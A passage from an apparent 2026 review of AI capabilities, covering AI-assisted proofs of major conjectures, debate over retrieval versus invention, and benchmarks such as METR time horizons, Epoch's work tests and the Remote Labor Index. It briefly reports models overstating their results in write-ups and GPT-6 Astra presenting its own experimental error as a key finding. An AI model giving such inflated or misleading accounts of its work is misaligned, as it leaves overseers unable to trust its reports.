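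Alpöge's timeline covers the 41 days from 6 October, when OpenAI announced an argument related to Stepanov's, to 16 November. Torres reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly, whereas OpenAI got most of the several hundred results it released in October from a single prompt each.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes.

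### Quantum computing and polyhedra

Earlier that month, a research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies appreciably across random inputs, at least one bit appreciably influences it. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until little uncertainty remains. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

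The start-up Physical Superintelligence built the system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The proof passed Lean's checks, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have also read and understood it.

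On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many steps it takes to travel between corners of a polyhedron along its edges. A cube has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, and getting from one corner to the opposite one takes 3 steps. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a shape with n faces in d dimensions needs at most n − d steps between any two corners. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needs 5% more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d limits the number of steps for every shape, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that one does.

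OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial limit holds for every shape. Checking shapes one at a time could not have settled this, because a larger polynomial can always cover any single counterexample. The model needed an infinite family of shapes and a proof that their longest trips eventually exceed any polynomial limit. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the company hasn't disclosed the prompt, the computing time or how much its researchers steered the work. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much of the new proof to credit to the model.

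### Recombining known techniques

Someone who thinks language models only retrieve could say that these proofs are new combinations of known mathematics. Mathematicians' accounts partly support this. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote after a first look that the Riemann proof appears to draw on the full power of modern work in two large fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres mentions, says the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

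The parts are easier to trace in the work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on a rival proof, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove a stronger version, without the outside force. Tao says their proof follows one of the expected routes, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

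Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI, within hours of each other, released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of computational problems, are different. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. If models from both companies could prove it in the same week, the necessary techniques were probably already in published work, although the companies may also have heard about each other's efforts.

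But a proof that recombines known material can still be hard to find. Alpöge's code builds directly only on Mathlib, and ultimately on Lean's three standard axioms. In the loosest sense, every Lean proof recombines known material, including proofs written by people. If a field has 1,000 known techniques and a proof needs ten of them in the right order, there are 10^30 possible sequences. Retrieval could supply the techniques, but finding the proof would still require choosing among the sequences.

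A new combination can also be useful beyond the problem it solves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Tao said the solution revealed a previously undescribed connection between the anatomy of integers, which studies how numbers break down into primes, and the theory of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. He thought the connection could matter well beyond this problem.

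### What a proof checker contributes

Another explanation is that models search for solutions and a proof checker verifies them. The checker explains a lot about the Riemann proof, which has 175,187 files. If each file had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, there would be about 17 mistakes on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 40 million. Neither people nor models are reliable enough to write 17 million correct lines without a checker.

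Lean can confirm that a step follows from earlier ones, but it can't supply the strategy, such as using a chain of √X theta lifts. Checking the steps also takes far longer to help when the strategy is wrong, since a system could prove thousands of correct lemmas that don't contribute to the final proof.

Solution search alone is a better explanation for some counterexamples. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July. The conjecture held that if a map made of polynomials can be reversed near every point, in a particularly regular way, then the whole map can be reversed by another map made of polynomials. One map that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute it, and anyone can check such a map with algebra. Finding the map may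 still take insight, but a system can test many candidates without understanding why one works.

Lean also checks only the formal proof, not any explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. A model's prose may therefore be a poor guide to where the key step in its formal proof came from.

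### What would count as a new concept

Yuan Cao claims that a language model can't produce a truly new idea on its own. To test this, mathematicians would need to distinguish new concepts from recombinations of existing ones. A reasonable standard is that a new concept introduces an object or construction that earlier work didn't contain and that people find useful for other problems. A new combination of techniques may prove an important theorem without meeting that standard.

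In March 2026, eight months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the Riemann hypothesis to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas (quoted by Williams). Alpöge's account suggests at least a new connection between Stepanov's use of multiplicity and long chains of theta lifts. Whether those chains are also a new type of mathematics depends on what people can do with them.

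Nobody can say yet whether the proof contains a new concept or recombines known ideas, because people are still trying to understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still relies on 13 unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can therefore explain how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate better than they can explain the estimate itself. A short proof of the estimate built around the chains would suggest a new concept, while recombination would be a better description if the estimate still needs hundreds of unrelated special arguments.

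It is also unclear whose idea it was. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, but he chose the setting that made the question possible. He works for Anthropic, so an account that flatters Claude helps his employer, but few mathematicians would want to give away credit for the most famous problem in their field. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a language model can contribute a decisive idea to a collaboration, but weaker evidence against Cao, whose claim is about a model working alone. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof may be a better test of that claim, since experts already understand it and can look for the origins of its main steps.

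A sceptic might also suspect that AI has solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, since some of the thousands of open problems probably have short solutions that people overlooked. This is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, points out that people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters didn't expect a proof until about 2035.

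These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that language models only retrieve. Document search explains the ten Erdős problems of 2025 but not proofs that nobody had written. A broader version, in which models retrieve methods and combine them, fits most of what mathematicians have reported. But a version broad enough to cover the Riemann hypothesis no longer sets a clear limit on what models can do.

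### Where models have been less inventive

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) gives a less impressive example from number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

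This task seems ideal for solution search because a program can check each new curve and score it by its rank. The searches improved the score without replacing the 20-year-old technique, which shows that a checker and a clear score don't automatically lead to new concepts. This may be partly because the goal was to set the next record, not to explain ranks, so there was little reason to abandon a method that still worked.

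Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The researchers asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

A likely reason for the failure is that the checks were slow and took a lot of compute. The lack of a checker can't explain it, because the task had an objective measure of success. Lean can check a lemma within seconds or minutes, but testing a training method means training a network, and the result may be partly due to chance. A model that can run only a few experiments needs better judgement about which ones to run.

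Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so the test measured recall and implementation as well as invention. They still didn't fully solve the task, so remembering the idea wasn't enough to reproduce its full benefit. This is some evidence against the view that models are weak at invention but strong at retrieval. The experiment covered only one method, so it provides little evidence about how often models would fail to invent others.

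### Research without a checker

Before the proofs of 2026, people had stated each problem precisely and agreed on what would count as a solution. Most research has neither advantage, so a scientist has to decide which question is worth asking, whether an experiment answers it, and when the evidence is good enough to stop.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Programming provides frequent feedback because code either runs or produces an error, but there is no similar signal when a working experiment fails to answer the question. This fits Kambhampati's view that models do best where training provided many checked examples. However, the study had only two questions, and the original authors may have favored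 their own approaches.

There is a little evidence to the contrary. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new, related result as a by-product. Claude offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It had apparently recognised that its failed attempt contained something worth reporting, which is part of the judgement that open-ended research requires. But this was one case that the company chose to publicise, and the result was still a theorem that Lean could check.

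Williams says AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner also has to combine known methods in a new way, but can't check in 28 minutes that every step is correct. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not give a model practice working with a couple who may not know what they want until they see a proposal, or avoiding mistakes that become apparent only on the day.

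## Performance on long practical work

Many of the questions used to test AI take a person minutes, but practical work such as planning a wedding can take months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, proposed a scale that covers longer work. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the time people typically take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR has updated the measurements since the paper was published.

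### How METR fits the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks with the same instructions as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

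P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of length h / 4^(1/b). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that length is three hours if b is 1 but 71 minutes if b is 0.6. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in what an employer could rely on them to do.

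GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, as in LeCun's error formula, its success rates on these taswould be similar. Success evidently also depends heavily on what a task requires.

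### Horizons in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

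Estimates at that length are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Just 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) also found that other reasonable shapes for the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

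The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or about every 131 days if the count starts in 2023. METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days for the later period, so the estimate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

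A steady doubling time also needn't mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found little difference between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

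### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or a freelancer could do it in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

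*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's next round of tests. The round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

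OpenAI reported the same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably overstate the error in METR's test, because the longer horizons were converted from Epoch AI's capabilities index rather than measured by METR. But they are consistent with OpenAI's report that models do worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

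### Work that somebody has to accept

The maintainers of an open-source project may reject code that passes every automatic test. METR (2026) studied code changes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. It found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents had no chance to respond to objections, as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit.

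Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes grading the quality of a change as well as whether it works. Cognition launched a second version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November. That was the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so even the leading model falls short of the maintainers' standard about half the time. Training by reward would tend to produce this gap, because a test suite can measure whether code runs but not whether the next programmer will struggle to read it.

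Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the percentage of the requirements for a human employee that the work meets. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at a score of 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%.

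*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six recent models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds were equally hard, the best average score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, but the number of tasks passed did not increase.

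A task with many requirements can go from hopeless to routine rather quickly as a model gets better at meeting each one. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it would meet them all 67% of the time. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

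Most of the failures Epoch describes are failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes the other faults harder to fix, because models gain little from trying again if they can't recognise a better attempt.

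### Freelance projects and a shop

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark of that name, which consists of 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

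The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. Eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave these results:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The Decoder reports a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so improvements in the models may not account for all of the sixfold rise. The best agent still couldn't complete about five in six projects, though later models, such as Fable 5.2, may do better.

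Even a high score would leave part of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The model doesn't have to find the client or work out what the client wants.

An agent that runs a business has to do those things too. In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claude then announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

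That model is now several generations old, and there is much less evidence about current ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. One demonstration can't show how often such a business would survive. Measuring that would take repeated trials with real customers and a fixed budget.

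### Getting easy questions right every time

An agent that fails at a long job may lack a necessary ability, or may have it but use it inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes with 544 questions that people typically solve in about a minute. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants, and models had to answer without tools.

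Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

The researchers multiply this figure across the four questions in a family. If a model gets three questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its family score is only 33%.

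The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

Inconsistent answers have almost disappeared with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its chance of at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of four right answers was 97.5%. When it gets a question wrong, it usually does so on every try, so asking again would rarely help. When the strong models fail one question in a family of four, they usually solve the other three, which suggests narrow blind spots rather than missing abilities.

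People make mistakes on these questions too. On the original questions, 90.8% of individual human answers were right, even though the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. They didn't test whether one person could answer all four variants correctly four times in a row. The exam shows that models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

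### What causes the failures

| Cause | Main evidence | Whose argument predicts it | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 73% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam | LeCun | Narrowed quickly |
| Judgement | Flawed experiments at Epoch, no useful test designs at METR | Sutton, Kambhampati | Narrowed, but still below an employee's standard |
| Memory | Low game scores when the harness deleted a model's reasoning | Component view | Narrowed with better harnesses |
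| Reliability | Family scores below single-try scores | LeCun | Narrowed in the best models |
| Lack of learning | Claude's return to discount codes | Sutton | Hardly measured |

The perception errors fit LeCun's claim that language models know too little about the physical world. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Reasoning for longer barely helps on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

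But this gap is closing fast. The vision score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. If these gains came from more training on images, they support the basis view, which counts such training among the known methods, but the scores alone don't show what the companies changed.

Kambhampati's retrieval argument predicts a different mistake, in which a model answers the familiar version of a question and overlooks a changed detail. Such errors, including accepting a false premise, made up only 8% of the wrong answers. They still occur, for example when a riddle's key constraint has been removed and the model gives the textbook solution anyway.

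The judgement failures are harder to reconcile with the basis view. Epoch and METR found the most problems on tasks where training had no reliable way to check the answer, as Sutton and Kambhampati would expect. METR's change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar is some evidence that judgement is improving too, though later than coding. But the grades come from people's opinions of a small number of tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

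These studies rarely identify memory as a separate cause, because most of the tasks give the agent what it needs at the start. The clearest evidence about memory is still that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC Prize's public games nearly tripled. Both the component view and the basis view can explain that increase.

The measured horizon doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is further evidence against the strongest form of LeCun's error argument. An employer would still care more about the 80% horizon or a 99% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

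These tests provide the least evidence about Sutton's main complaint, that models don't learn on the job. Agents in METR's tests and the Remote Labor Index start each task without any history. A freelancer on a twentieth project for the same client knows which drafts that client rejected and why, but an agent given 20 unrelated projects can't show whether it could have learned this too. Claude's discount codes are the kind of failure Sutton would predict, but they are one incident involving an old model. A better test would give an agent 20 projects for the same client in order, with the client's comments after each, and compare its improvement with that of a freelancer who was also new to the client.
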